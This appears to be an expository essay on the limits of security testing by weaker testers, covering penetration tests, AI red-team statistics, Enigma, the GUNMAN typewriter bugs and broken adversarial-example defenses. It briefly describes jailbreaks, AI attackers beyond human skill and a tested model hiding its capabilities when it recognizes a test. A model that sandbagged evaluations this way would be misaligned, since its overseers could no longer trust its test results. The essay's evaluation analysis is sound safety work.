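# Testing defenses with attackers weaker than the real one: what the evidence shows

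## What a security test measures and what it leaves out

Security testing means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find out whether its defenses hold. Companies and governments pay for such tests, and developers of AI models now run them too. The people or programs that carry out the test are called testers. An attacker, or adversary, is anyone who tries to defeat the defenses for real. Owners use the results to support claims about attackers, some of whom may be far stronger than any of the testers.

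Suppose a company's employees all sign in through one login server. The company hires three people to spend two weeks trying to get in without a valid password. They look for a flaw, a weakness an attacker could use. For example, the server might accept user names longer than the memory set aside for them, so the extra characters overwrite adjacent memory. A working program that takes control of the server by sending such a name is called an exploit.

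A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope and time. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that testers work with "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into four phases. In the planning phase, the testers and the system's owner settle permission, goals and rules. In the discovery phase, the testers scan the system, note which software it runs, and check that software against databases of known flaws and their own knowledge. In the attack phase, they try to break in, returning to discovery whenever a little access opens up more of the system. The fourth phase, reporting, runs alongside the other three.

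Real tests can be even smaller than the imaginary one. In June 2021 the security firm Radically Open Security tested a gateway in the European Union's digital COVID certificate system and audited its source code. The total effort was nine days, including one for writing the report.

A red team plays a realistic opponent against a whole organization, system or AI model, which is a broader job. A red team hired by the same company might ignore the login server and phone the help desk, pretending to be an employee who has forgotten a password. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. They complain that AI developers have narrowed the idea, because most AI red teams attack the model and neglect the product, the users and the organization around it.

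Either kind of test relies on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For the login server, the attacker might be a stranger on the internet who has no account or inside help and wants to read employees' email. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) points out that a threat model covers some attacks, deliberately excludes others, and omits still others because nobody drawing it up thought of them.

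### Success and failure do not weigh the same

Suppose one of the three testers gets in on the ninth day. The company now knows that its server has a flaw. A student's break-in is as strong evidence of the flaw as a veteran's, because anyone can rerun the exploit and confirm that it works.

Suppose the two weeks pass and nobody gets in. The server may have no flaw. It may also have one that these three people would have found in a third week, one they would not have found in ten years, or one in a component that the contract put off limits. The company cannot tell which from this null result alone. How strongly the result suggests that the server is secure depends on how likely the testers were to find a flaw if there was one, so the company has to know something about the testers. Böhme gives an example of how much the individual tester matters. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest, one man, Manfred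 Paul, demonstrated working exploits for Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, even though Google has a dedicated red team that many consider the best in the world.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) formally states an asymmetry in what observations can show about security. One break-in shows that a login server is not in the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes, but no observation can show that it is in that set, because a break-in could still happen later. Naming a period ("no break-in before June") makes the claim testable, but it can't be confirmed until June, which is too late for anyone deciding today whether to trust the server.

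Herley also argues that if nobody can observe that a system is secure, nobody can refute the claim that it needs one more defense. He used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that does not disprove the advice to use a longer one. The claim that a stronger attacker might still get in can't be refuted either. It may be true, but an owner who acts on every version of it will keep adding defenses without learning which ones are unnecessary.

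According to guidance on Cybertzar's website, a well-scoped test that finds no flaws can give confidence that the tested components had no common or publicly known flaws at the time. Some testers claim more. After a February 2023 test found very few flaws in the software product verinice.veo, the firm RedTeam Pentesting wrote, in a passage that appears in verinice's *Tests & Pentests*, "Overall, the tested system is secure". The firm added that it meant the system's intended use, but it was still drawing a conclusion about all the system's flaws from the few that one team found.

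### What an attacker may have that a tester lacks

A tester's or attacker's reach is the set of flaws they can find and use. An attacker's reach can exceed a tester's for several reasons, and an owner with a budget can address only some of them.

The most obvious difference between testers and real attackers is time. Three testers working for two weeks put in about 240 hours. NIST notes that tests often have a narrow scope because time is limited, while attackers can take as long as they need. Attackers can also wait for new flaws, since an update next month may introduce one that didn't exist during the test. Money matters too, because it pays for machines and other people's work. An attacker who has stolen the server's password file can spread the guessing over many computers, or buy an exploit that nobody has published. The company can also buy more tester time and more machines, but only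 within its budget.

Access is the easiest thing for a system's owner to give a tester, because the owner already has it. NIST describes internal tests in which the testers start behind the firewall with an ordinary employee's account, or even an administrator's privileges. These testers can start with more access than most attackers have. It is harder for the owner to give testers an attacker's freedom of method. Owners may forbid tools that could crash a working system, or allow them only at certain hours, and no lawful contract lets a tester blackmail the administrator.

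A company can keep replacing its testers with better ones until it has the best people alive who are willing to work for it. But it also has to recognize them. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about a careless drone startup, a security professional doubts that people without the deeper skill can tell who has it, which would make it hard for them to hire well.

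Testers cannot look for a kind of attack they do not know exists, however large their budget. Böhme gives two examples. In 2018 Google gave Android users a tool for cropping pictures, and in 2023 researchers discovered that the cropped-away part stayed in the file. Someone who had cropped a credit card out of a photograph might therefore have sent the card along with it. Checking the cropped picture by eye would not have revealed the problem. The other example is seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers had proved mathematically that it did not leak secrets. The Spectre attack appeared four years after the proof. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and running ahead, which leaves small differences in timing from which an attacker can infer a secret. The proof did not cover timing. The company could hardly have asked its three testers to look for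 Spectre before anyone had thought of it.

### The assurance gap

Assurance is justified confidence that a defense does what its owner claims for it. The assurance gap is the difference between what tests by weaker attackers support and what an owner claims about stronger ones. As an argument it runs:

1. Testers find only flaws within their own reach, and only within the scope and time of the test.
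2. A null result is therefore evidence about flaws within that reach.
3. Some attackers can find and use flaws beyond it.
4. A null result gives no information about flaws beyond the testers' reach.
5. So a null result does not support the claim that the defense will hold against those attackers.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and the real attacker's advantages in time, skill and the rest make premise 3 hard to deny. Premise 4 is too strong as it stands. If programmers who leave no easy flaws also tend to leave fewer hard ones, then a clean result from three ordinary testers is some evidence about what an extraordinary attacker would find. But that tendency has to be shown empirically for the kind of system in question. It also looks weakest where it is needed most, because programmers cannot take care over a property that nobody knows about. seL4 was built with exceptional care and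 was still vulnerable to Spectre. A more defensible premise 4 would be that a null result gives little information about flaws the testers could not have found, unless separate evidence links those flaws to the ones they could. With that change, the conclusion holds for the null result taken alone.

The login server may still be secure. If it has no flaws, it is safe from every attacker, however clever. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), an earlier dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he argues that an enemy's higher IQ does not matter if the system has no way to misbehave. But passing a test against weaker attackers does not give the owner enough reason to believe that the server is safe from stronger ones.

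### Schneier's law

Cryptographers ran into the problem early, because the first person to test a cipher is usually its designer. Bruce Schneier (1998) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that anyone, from clueless amateur to leading expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". The hard part is making one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. A designer who tests his own cipher has already repaired every weakness he can see. He will fail to break it whether it is strong or weak, so his failure is no evidence that it is strong.

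Schneier tells of an amateur who kept bringing a cryptographer new versions of a broken cipher. After a few rounds, the cryptographer set out three envelopes, each containing a different attack, and told him to take one and return only after he had discovered the other two, but he never came back. Schneier's own team spent over 1,000 hours analyzing a single algorithm, its cipher Twofish, roughly four times the effort of the login server test. Schneier says the team would have had no confidence in that analysis without its experience of breaking other people's designs.

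The writer Cory Doctorow named the remark "Schneier's law" in 2004 and worded it to cover any security system. *Schneier's Law* quotes an earlier version from Charles Babbage, who observed in 1864 that everyone slightly acquainted with deciphering believes he can construct a cipher nobody else can solve. Schneier thinks the real mistake is treating your own failure to break a system as evidence that it is unbreakable. He suggests asking what the person vouching for the system has broken before, which helps show how capable an attacker that person is.

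Repeated testing can reproduce the mistake on a larger scale. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, imagines an engineer whose first three bridges collapse, each lasting a little longer than the one before. The fourth has stood for a month and survived two rainstorms. A company has similarly weak evidence of security if it patches its login server after every successful break-in and stops testing when the same three testers can no longer get in.

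### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) describes a habit of looking for ways things can go wrong. Schneier's example is a toy ant farm sold with a card that the buyer mails to the company to receive live ants. His first thought was that the company would send ants to anyone he named. Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue uses the same term but divides the concept in two.

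Ordinary testing misses security flaws because the inputs that trigger them can be extremely rare. A one-kilobyte input can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different forms. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the system misbehave. An input chosen at random then has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of causing trouble, so even at a billion inputs per second, the system would almost certainly run without incident until the end of the universe. An adversary who understands the system can search for a bad input and may find one in an afternoon. Ordinary use therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a deliberate search would succeed, and a weak search may give little evidence about whether a strong one would.

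Yudkowsky calls the easier half of the skill, imagining attacks and blocking each one, ordinary paranoia. A programmer with this skill worries that someone will read the login server's password file, so he encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere. But the server can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may get the server to decrypt them. The deeper skill is to distrust one's own assumptions, in this case the assumption that nobody will read the file. The standard solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that cannot be turned back into the password. The server scrambles each login attempt the same way and compares the results, so an attacker who steals the file cannot log in with the hashes it contains.

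The dialogue recommends writing down why one believes a system is safe, in factual statements that do not mention success or failure. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes two beliefs: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The second follows from assuming one attempt per second per connection, fewer than 300,000 connections, and less than a month of trying, which allows about 780 billion guesses. If the passwords are random, 50 bits means about 1.1 quadrillion possibilities, so a trillion guesses give roughly one chance in 1,100 of guessing a particular password. This calculation does not depend on the attacker's intelligence, but it does assume that every guess goes through the server. An attacker with the stolen file of password hashes can guess on his own machines, and at a billion guesses a second he would try every possibility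 in about 13 days.

The method replaces a question about how clever the attacker is with questions about facts. This is its appeal but also its weakness, because some of the facts may be wrong in ways the designer has not imagined. The dialogue argues by example, without data on whether systems designed this way last longer, and it describes the line between the two skills as fuzzy. A reader who commented on its sequel proposed a more direct test, which does bring in real adversaries: make a copy of the system available and pay anyone who breaks it. Another reader replied that companies already refuse to pay for flaws that look minor to the person in charge. Even a generous bounty tests the system only against the abilities of the people who try to claim it.

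### Attackers beyond human skill

A company with enough money and patience can, in principle, hire testers as good as the human attackers it fears, because both come from the same population. If the attacker is an AI system more capable than any human tester, Premise 3 is true by assumption, and the company cannot hire people with the missing skill, though another AI system might supply it. Such an attacker could have the other advantages too, since its operator can run many copies at once for as long as the computing budget lasts. AI systems have already found flaws in software that people had tested for years.

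In some cases the AI system is also what the defense is supposed to contain. MIRI's dialogue mentions a conversation about an AI system that might improve itself overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought it unlikely that the system would gain power so fast. Yudkowsky answered that a designer should not have to guess, and that the system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself past a set limit until a programmer has checked. This removes the assumption about speed, just as hashing removes the assumption about the password file, but the designer still has to assume that the measurement and the suspension work. Human testers would have to check that against a system able to find flaws they cannot.

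## How much evidence a failed attack gives

The company can use the likelihood ratio to weigh the three testers' failure to break into its login server. This ratio is the probability that the testers would fail if the server has a flaw, divided by the probability that they would fail if it has none. The company multiplies its earlier odds that the server has a flaw by this ratio to get its new odds.

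Suppose the company starts with a 50% belief that the server has a flaw, which is even odds. If the testers would find nine such flaws out of ten, they had a 10% chance of failing against a flawed server and a 100% chance of failing against a flawless one. The ratio of those chances is 0.1, so the odds of a flaw fall to 1 to 10 and the belief falls to 9%. If the testers would find only one such flaw in five, the ratio is 0.8, and the same report of a failed attack lowers the belief only to 44%.

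### Success against safe and unsafe targets

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests in which red teams try to get harmful output from AI models. The calculation needs two rates. The rate q₁ is the probability that a testing procedure succeeds against a model whose risk is too high, and q₀ is the probability that it succeeds against a model whose risk is acceptable. If n independent trials all fail, the likelihood ratio is

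[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Kaur converts such ratios into bits, where each bit of evidence for safety halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed campaign has a ratio of one ninth, or 3.17 bits, which lowers a 50% belief that the model is unsafe to 10%. If q₀ is also 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the failure is no evidence. If q₀ is 0.85, five failed campaigns give only 2.92 bits in total. Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them.

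Testers can report a success against a safe target if they misjudge the result. This is unlikely with the login server, because anyone can rerun the exploit, so q₀ is close to zero. AI tests often rely on a program to decide whether an answer is harmful. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red team that reported many successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse), most of which were actually refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Simple scorers like this flag about 90% of real successes and about 30% of harmless answers. If one attempt in a hundred really works, only about 3% of the successes they report are real.

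Developers usually publish an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that these rates are often not a sound basis for calling one system safer than another. Kaur objects that a procedure with a high success rate against unsafe models is informative only if it succeeds less often against safe ones.

The formula is easy to misuse by setting n too high. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has run one trial, because the prompts depend on one another. Counting them as a hundred trials would turn 3.17 bits into 317. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. If the three testers at the login server shared their notes, their two weeks of work were a single trial.

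### No failures in 520 prompts

If the tester uses a fixed list of prompts without adjusting it along the way, each prompt can count as a trial. Medicine has a rule for trials in which an event never occurs. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed surgeons who reported operations without a death or complication. If something has not happened in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. This is because, at a true rate of p, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n.

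AdvBench, a public set of adversarial prompts, has 520 entries. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, its harm rate on prompts of that kind is, with 95% confidence, at most 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure. This limit also holds only if the examiner would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever zero harms are recorded.

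The prompts in a benchmark often give less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would, because benchmark authors write many of them from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will tend to refuse others from the same template. To account for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family (those sharing a template) and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts give about as much evidence as 153 independent ones.

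Testers need far more prompts to test for rare harms. To cut the odds that a model fails at a rate of 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of ten, a tester needs 458 clean answers. The same test takes 4,602 clean answers for a rate of one in 1,000 rather than half that, and 460,514 for one in 100,000. Kaur derives the lowest rate that a tester can usefully check with N prompts. For a clean run to multiply the odds of the higher rate by τ or less, that rate must be at least about −ln τ / [N(1 − r)], where r is the lower rate as a fraction of the higher. With 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and the weak aim of halving the odds, the limit is about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other evidence.

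All of this concerns how often a model gives harmful answers, and by that measure a single failure can look harmless. A model with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one favors a lower rate. Whether a model can produce a given output at all is a separate question. A reproducible failure nearly settles it, but a test with no failures, however long, barely changes the odds. A determined attacker cares mostly about whether the output is possible, since one working prompt is enough.

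### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers of safety-critical software had already found that a record without failures gives limited evidence. Civil airliners were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how far failure-free testing can support such a claim. For an observer who starts with no real opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing.

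After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of a million more is about 0.1%. For a 50% chance of a billion more, an observer must first see a billion hours without a failure, which takes about 114,000 years. A thousand computers running side by side would still need 114 years.

An observer who thinks well of the programmers can start from a stronger belief that the program is reliable, but Littlewood and Strigini worked out how strong that belief would have to be. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. That observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test began, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

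In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. They also complained that others had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per use, when their point was that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but longer tests don't settle whether the simulation is realistic or whether the program that checks the results is right. Their 1993 paper suggests handling such doubts cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the argument is false. Then, if there is a 1% chance that the simulation is wrong in some important way, confidence can't exceed 99%, even after a billion hours of testing.

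### Attackers who choose their inputs

These calculations assume that future inputs will resemble those in the test, but an attacker has every reason to make them different. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, tried to apply the mathematics of reliability to security and immediately met this problem. When software fails by accident, its inputs follow a fairly stable pattern. An attacker picks inputs to cause a failure, drops a line of attack when it seems exhausted, learns about the system along the way, and may invent an attack that neither she nor the owner had imagined. Because the pattern keeps changing, past inputs are a poor sample of future ones.

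Kaur makes the same point with a hypothetical model that is harmful only on one kind of prompt, which the testers almost never send and the attacker almost always does. The testers can find no harm while the attacker succeeds nearly every time. A clean result on inputs drawn one way therefore sets no upper limit on the harm rate for inputs drawn another way, unless something else links the two. When Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark with 9,089 real user requests, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. That comparison covers ordinary use, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

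Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker needs to break in, where effort combines money, time, experience and ability. The simplest version of their model adds up everyone's effort, so a thousand small attacks count as much as one large attack of the same total size. They doubted this and wondered whether a system might instead be "waiting for an attack beyond some suitably defined threshold". If so, any number of attacks below the threshold could fail without revealing much about an attack above it.

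They were not sure that attackers are always worse than accidents. In a footnote they observe that people share much of their "cultural baggage", so accidents may sometimes be more surprising than attacks. This is somewhat reassuring about human attackers, who may think of roughly the same things as human testers, but less so about an AI attacker, which could try things that people don't think of.

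### The floor under a null result

Kaur's formula can be extended to an attacker with a greater reach than the testers, although Kaur's paper does not do this. The extension adds one quantity, b, which is the share of the flaws usable by the stronger attacker that are beyond the testers' reach. For simplicity, suppose that the server has either one flaw the stronger attacker can use or none, and that in each campaign the testers have a probability m of missing a flaw within their reach.

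If the server has no flaw, the testers always fail. If it has one, they fail in every campaign either because the flaw is beyond their reach, which has probability b, or because it is within reach and they missed it n times in a row. The likelihood ratio is therefore

b + (1 − b)mⁿ

Running more campaigns shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change b, so the ratio cannot fall below b. False alarms do not affect this limit, because they are equally common on a server whose flaw is out of reach and on a server with no flaw.

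Suppose the company starts with a 50% belief that its defense has a flaw, the testers miss 10% of the flaws within their reach, and b, the share of flaws beyond their reach, is 0.6. One failed campaign then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.64 and lowers the belief in a flaw to 39%. Even a thousand more failed campaigns by the same testers would not lower it below 37.5%. The table gives the belief for several values of b.

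| Share of flaws beyond reach (b) | After 1 failed campaign | After 2 | After any number, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16.0% | 9.8% | 9.1% |
| 0.6 | 39.0% | 37.7% | 37.5% |
| 0.95 | 48.8% | 48.7% | 48.7% |

Testers contribute nearly all they can in the first one or two campaigns. After that, any remaining flaw is almost certainly one they cannot find. With b at 0.6, this probability is already 94% after one failed campaign.

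An owner who treats failed campaigns as independent can get a badly wrong answer from Kaur's formula. With b at 0.6, the testers find 36% of all the flaws the attacker could use. If the owner sets q₁ to 0.36 and raises 0.64 to the fifth power for five failed campaigns, the belief falls to about 10%, when the correct figure is 37.5%. Even new testers with no shared notes have the same blind spot if none of them can find the flaw.

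The tests do not reveal b. In the same example, the chance that one campaign finds nothing is 82% if b is 0.6 and 98% if b is 0.95, so a null result favors the larger value by a factor of only 1.19. Further null results cannot raise that factor above 1.22. Two owners who disagree about b can see the same null results and still disagree. Tests that find flaws do not settle the value of b either, because those flaws are by definition within the testers' reach.

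### Positive controls

The probability of missing a flaw that the testers are able to find is easier to measure. The owner gives the testers a target known to be flawed, called a positive control, and records how often they succeed. The company could give an old version of its login server, with a flaw it has since repaired, to several teams that have not seen it. For AI models, the control is a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models and almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The model under test may also recognize the test and hide what it can do. The success rate measured on a reference model that hides less would then be too high for the model under test.

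Planted flaws are a useful control only to the extent that they resemble the flaws that matter. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues tested this resemblance for fuzzers, which are programs that feed many machine-made inputs to other software and watch for crashes. The team ran eight fuzzers on programs in which other people or tools had planted flaws, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the programs also contained at least 50 real, publicly known flaws. In those three, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted flaws and none of the real ones.

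Part of the gap came from the set-up, because most of the real flaws needed a memory checker that the experiment did not switch on, and 17 of them needed command-line options that it did not use. In a later experiment, improved versions of two fuzzers occasionally found three of the four real flaws in one program. But the position of the flaws also mattered. About 85% of the planted flaws lay at most one step from code that the fuzzers reached easily, while two real flaws that the researchers traced by hand lay at least two functions away.

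An owner who used the planted flaws as a control would have estimated the fuzzers' success rate at 76% and concluded that a clean run cut the odds of a flaw to about a quarter of what they had been. But under the same settings, a clean run should have left the odds of a real flaw about the same. The owner would not have discovered the missing options from the control either, because the fuzzers could find the planted flaws without them.

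Controls are better for exposing weak testers than for confirming strong ones. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) start from the principle that tests which miss artificial flaws will probably miss real ones too. Finding artificial flaws, however, doesn't show that a test would find real ones. Real flaws that are already public make more natural controls, but as Bundt and colleagues point out, they may favor the methods that found them.

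No positive control can measure b for an attacker beyond human skill, because somebody has to understand a flaw before planting it. A company could plant a kind of flaw its testers had never seen and learn something useful about how they cope with novelty. But the test would still only measure how well they find flaws that people already know about, and b concerns unknown flaws.

### How much information is left

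The failed penetration test still gave some evidence, since it lowered the belief from 50% to 39%. If the attacker has the same reach as the testers, b is zero and the belief falls further, to 9%. Most attackers are not exceptionally skilled, so penetration testing is worth paying for.

The reply is stronger if a flawed server has several flaws, rather than the single flaw in the example, because the testers need to find only one. The floor is then the probability that every flaw is beyond their reach. With five flaws, each beyond reach with an independent probability of 0.6, the floor is about 0.08 and the belief that the server is flawed can fall to 7%. The floor also drops if careless programmers tend to leave easy and hard flaws together.

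That tendency helps most in the first test of software that hasn't been repaired. After repairs, a retest by the same people that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the easy flaws that would have shown the programmers' carelessness are gone.

Even flaws within the testers' reach can survive if there are enough of them. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug, while a defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000. The defender has only a 1% chance of finding the attacker's bug, despite having 10,000 times the testing time and being able to find any of the bugs. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, ten times what the assumptions give.) Anderson's proposed solutions include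 removing a whole class of flaws with a single repair and keeping the security-critical core small enough to search thoroughly.

Whether the remaining information is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur sets the required ratio at 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to trust an unsafe system than to delay needlessly, and O is the starting odds that the system is unsafe. From even odds, a company that considers a break-in a hundred times as bad as a delay needs a ratio of 0.01. If b is above 0.01, no number of failed attacks can bring the ratio that low. With b at 0.6, failed attacks would not be enough even for a company that considered a break-in only twice as bad as a delay, because it would need a ratio of 0.5.

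## Defenses that passed their makers' tests and then fell

Nobody can measure in advance what share of a defense's flaws its testers are unable to find. But when a stronger attacker breaks a defense that its makers had tested, the records can show what the tests missed. Germany's Enigma cipher machine and the electric typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow are two unusually well documented cases. Machine-learning researchers have also re-tested whole groups of published defenses, which makes it possible to count how many survive.

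### Enigma

The Berlin engineer Arthur Scherbius designed Enigma, a portable machine that enciphered a message as the operator typed it. *Enigma* dates its adoption to 1926 for the German navy, 1928 for the army and 1935 for the air force. The operator chose a key by setting the machine's rotors and, on military models from 1930, by plugging cables into a board that swapped pairs of letters. According to *Delusions of Intelligence*, a book about Germany's misplaced trust in its ciphers, Scherbius's firm advertised more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter. Miller, who calculated the number of possible settings for the US National Security Agency (NSA), thinks German forces relied on the machine because it had so many. But that number only determines how long it would take to try every setting, which the codebreakers did not intend to do.

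The German army tested its first Enigma in 1927, and reviews continued until almost the end of the war. *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly secret NSA history by Meyer, reconstructs this work from captured papers and interrogations. German mathematicians concluded that an attacker would need about 30 messages enciphered from the same starting position, and that the plugboard would withstand every attack they knew of. By then a small group of young Polish mathematicians was already reading Enigma messages.

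After conquering Poland in 1939, the Germans found deciphered German messages among captured Polish papers. They reviewed the machine again and this time found a weakness. Operators enciphered each message's setting twice, and in some cases the repetition would let a codebreaker recover the key. Doing so would take either a special deciphering machine or a long run on punched-card equipment, and according to a German account that Meyer quotes, "it appeared doubtful that the Poles had carried out so great a task". But the Poles had built such a machine, the bomba, in 1938. After the Germans changed the procedure in early 1940 and raised the number of plugged letter pairs from six to ten, they were no longer worried.

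The Germans had little chance of learning the method from prisoners, because the Polish officers they questioned were too senior to know the details. They discovered that the Polish cipher bureau had paid two mathematics students exceptionally large salaries, but could not find them. Meyer suspects that senior German cryptanalysts were reluctant to believe that a few students could do what they themselves could not. If so, they made the mistake that Schneier's law describes and took their own failure to break the machine as a sign that nobody could.

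The British and Americans then put far more effort into the problem than the Poles had. They built codebreaking machines, stole and captured keys, and by Meyer's count employed 13,000 people at two centers in the Washington area alone. A prisoner in North Africa told the Germans about a very large Allied collection of punched-card equipment, but nobody followed it up. In August 1943 a German agent in Washington reported that the Allies were reading orders to U-boats. That month, Allied forces turned up at every U-boat rendezvous over nine days. The German navy blamed radar and treason rather than its cipher.

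Reviewers reached a different conclusion once they assumed a stronger attacker. In 1944 the navy assigned a lieutenant, Frowein, to study Enigma's security, and within a few months he showed that an attacker could recover the key from 50 letters of correctly guessed text. An army study the same year found that an attacker with enough machinery might need only four messages from the same starting position, compared with the earlier reviewers' estimate of about 30. According to the publisher's summary of *Delusions of Intelligence*, the many internal investigations all certified the ciphers as secure. But Meyer's documents suggest that by 1944 some of the people doing those investigations no longer believed this, although their superiors still called Enigma unbreakable after the war.

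The doubters' precautions did not help much. Commanders moved their most sensitive messages to a cipher teleprinter, but the Allies were reading its traffic too. A new type of rotor was ready for production in February 1943, but officials delayed it because they still considered Enigma secure.

The Allies' decisive advantage was the number of people and machines they committed. By 1939 the reviewers had correctly described the weakness, but they underestimated how much work an enemy would do to exploit it.

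### Project GUNMAN

From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence collected text from 16 IBM Selectric typewriters, 13 in the US embassy in Moscow and three in the consulate in Leningrad. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), an NSA history of the affair, each bug was hidden inside a metal bar that looked solid. It sensed the movement of the parts that positioned the typing ball and sent the data by radio to a nearby listening post. Soviet agents most likely installed the bugs while the typewriters were passing through customs.

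American inspection teams searched the embassy for bugs during those years and did not find these. Much of their equipment dated from the 1950s, and the Soviets had designed the bug to evade it. Its radio bursts were too short for the older instruments to register. It transmitted in the same band as Soviet television stations, filtered out the signals that another type of detector was built to pick up, and could be switched off remotely while inspectors were in the building. This was an adaptive attack, one that the attacker designs or adjusts against the particular defense in use. Searches with such equipment were about as likely to find nothing in a bugged embassy as in a clean one, so eight years of finding nothing provided almost no evidence that it was clean.

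One inspection came closer. In 1978, the year inspectors found an unexplained antenna in the embassy chimney, a technician examined the typewriters. He assumed that any bug would alter the power supply, so he x-rayed only the motor, its starting capacitor and the switch. According to Maneki, the bugs then ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. (Her list of shipments does include one mains-powered machine, sent to Moscow in November 1977.)

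In August 1983 the NSA learned that another government had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. NSA analysts examined the bug and concluded that anyone who had built something so expensive would have built more. With the president's approval, the agency shipped about ten tons of replacement equipment to Moscow and brought eleven tons home to examine. About 25 people compared x-rays of each item with x-rays of clean equipment. On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, x-rayed the whole machine and found the bug.

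The NSA had better methods than the embassy's inspectors, but it also had reason to believe there was something to find. Even so, many of its staff had expected the bug to be in cipher equipment. The technician who found it said he had been lucky, because after so many hours looking at x-rays he could easily have missed it. The Soviets had been more cautious about electric typewriters, the kind of machine that held the bug, and did not let their own staff type classified documents on them.

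### Defenses for image classifiers

Enigma and GUNMAN are single cases, whereas in machine learning, researchers publish many defenses with their own test results, and other researchers can try to break them under the same rules. Much of this work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. An altered photograph of a cat may look unchanged to a person, while the model mistakes the cat for a truck. Researchers usually score a defense by its accuracy under attack, which is the share of images the model still classifies correctly.

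Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defenses that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted that year. They attacked each defense within its own threat model, including its limit on how much an attacker could change an image. Six of the nine failed completely, one failed partly, and two held. The seven that failed had kept standard attack programs from finding images the model would misclassify, but such images still existed, so the makers' tests had measured the weakness of the attack programs.

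Two of the teams had considered stronger attacks and decided that nobody could carry them out. One team's defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The team wrote that an attack covering many more of the random choices would be "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it ran. Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy to zero. The PixelDefend team also judged it infeasible to attack the whole system at once, partly because of the computation required. The team had claimed 46% accuracy, but an attack on the whole system reduced accuracy to 9%.

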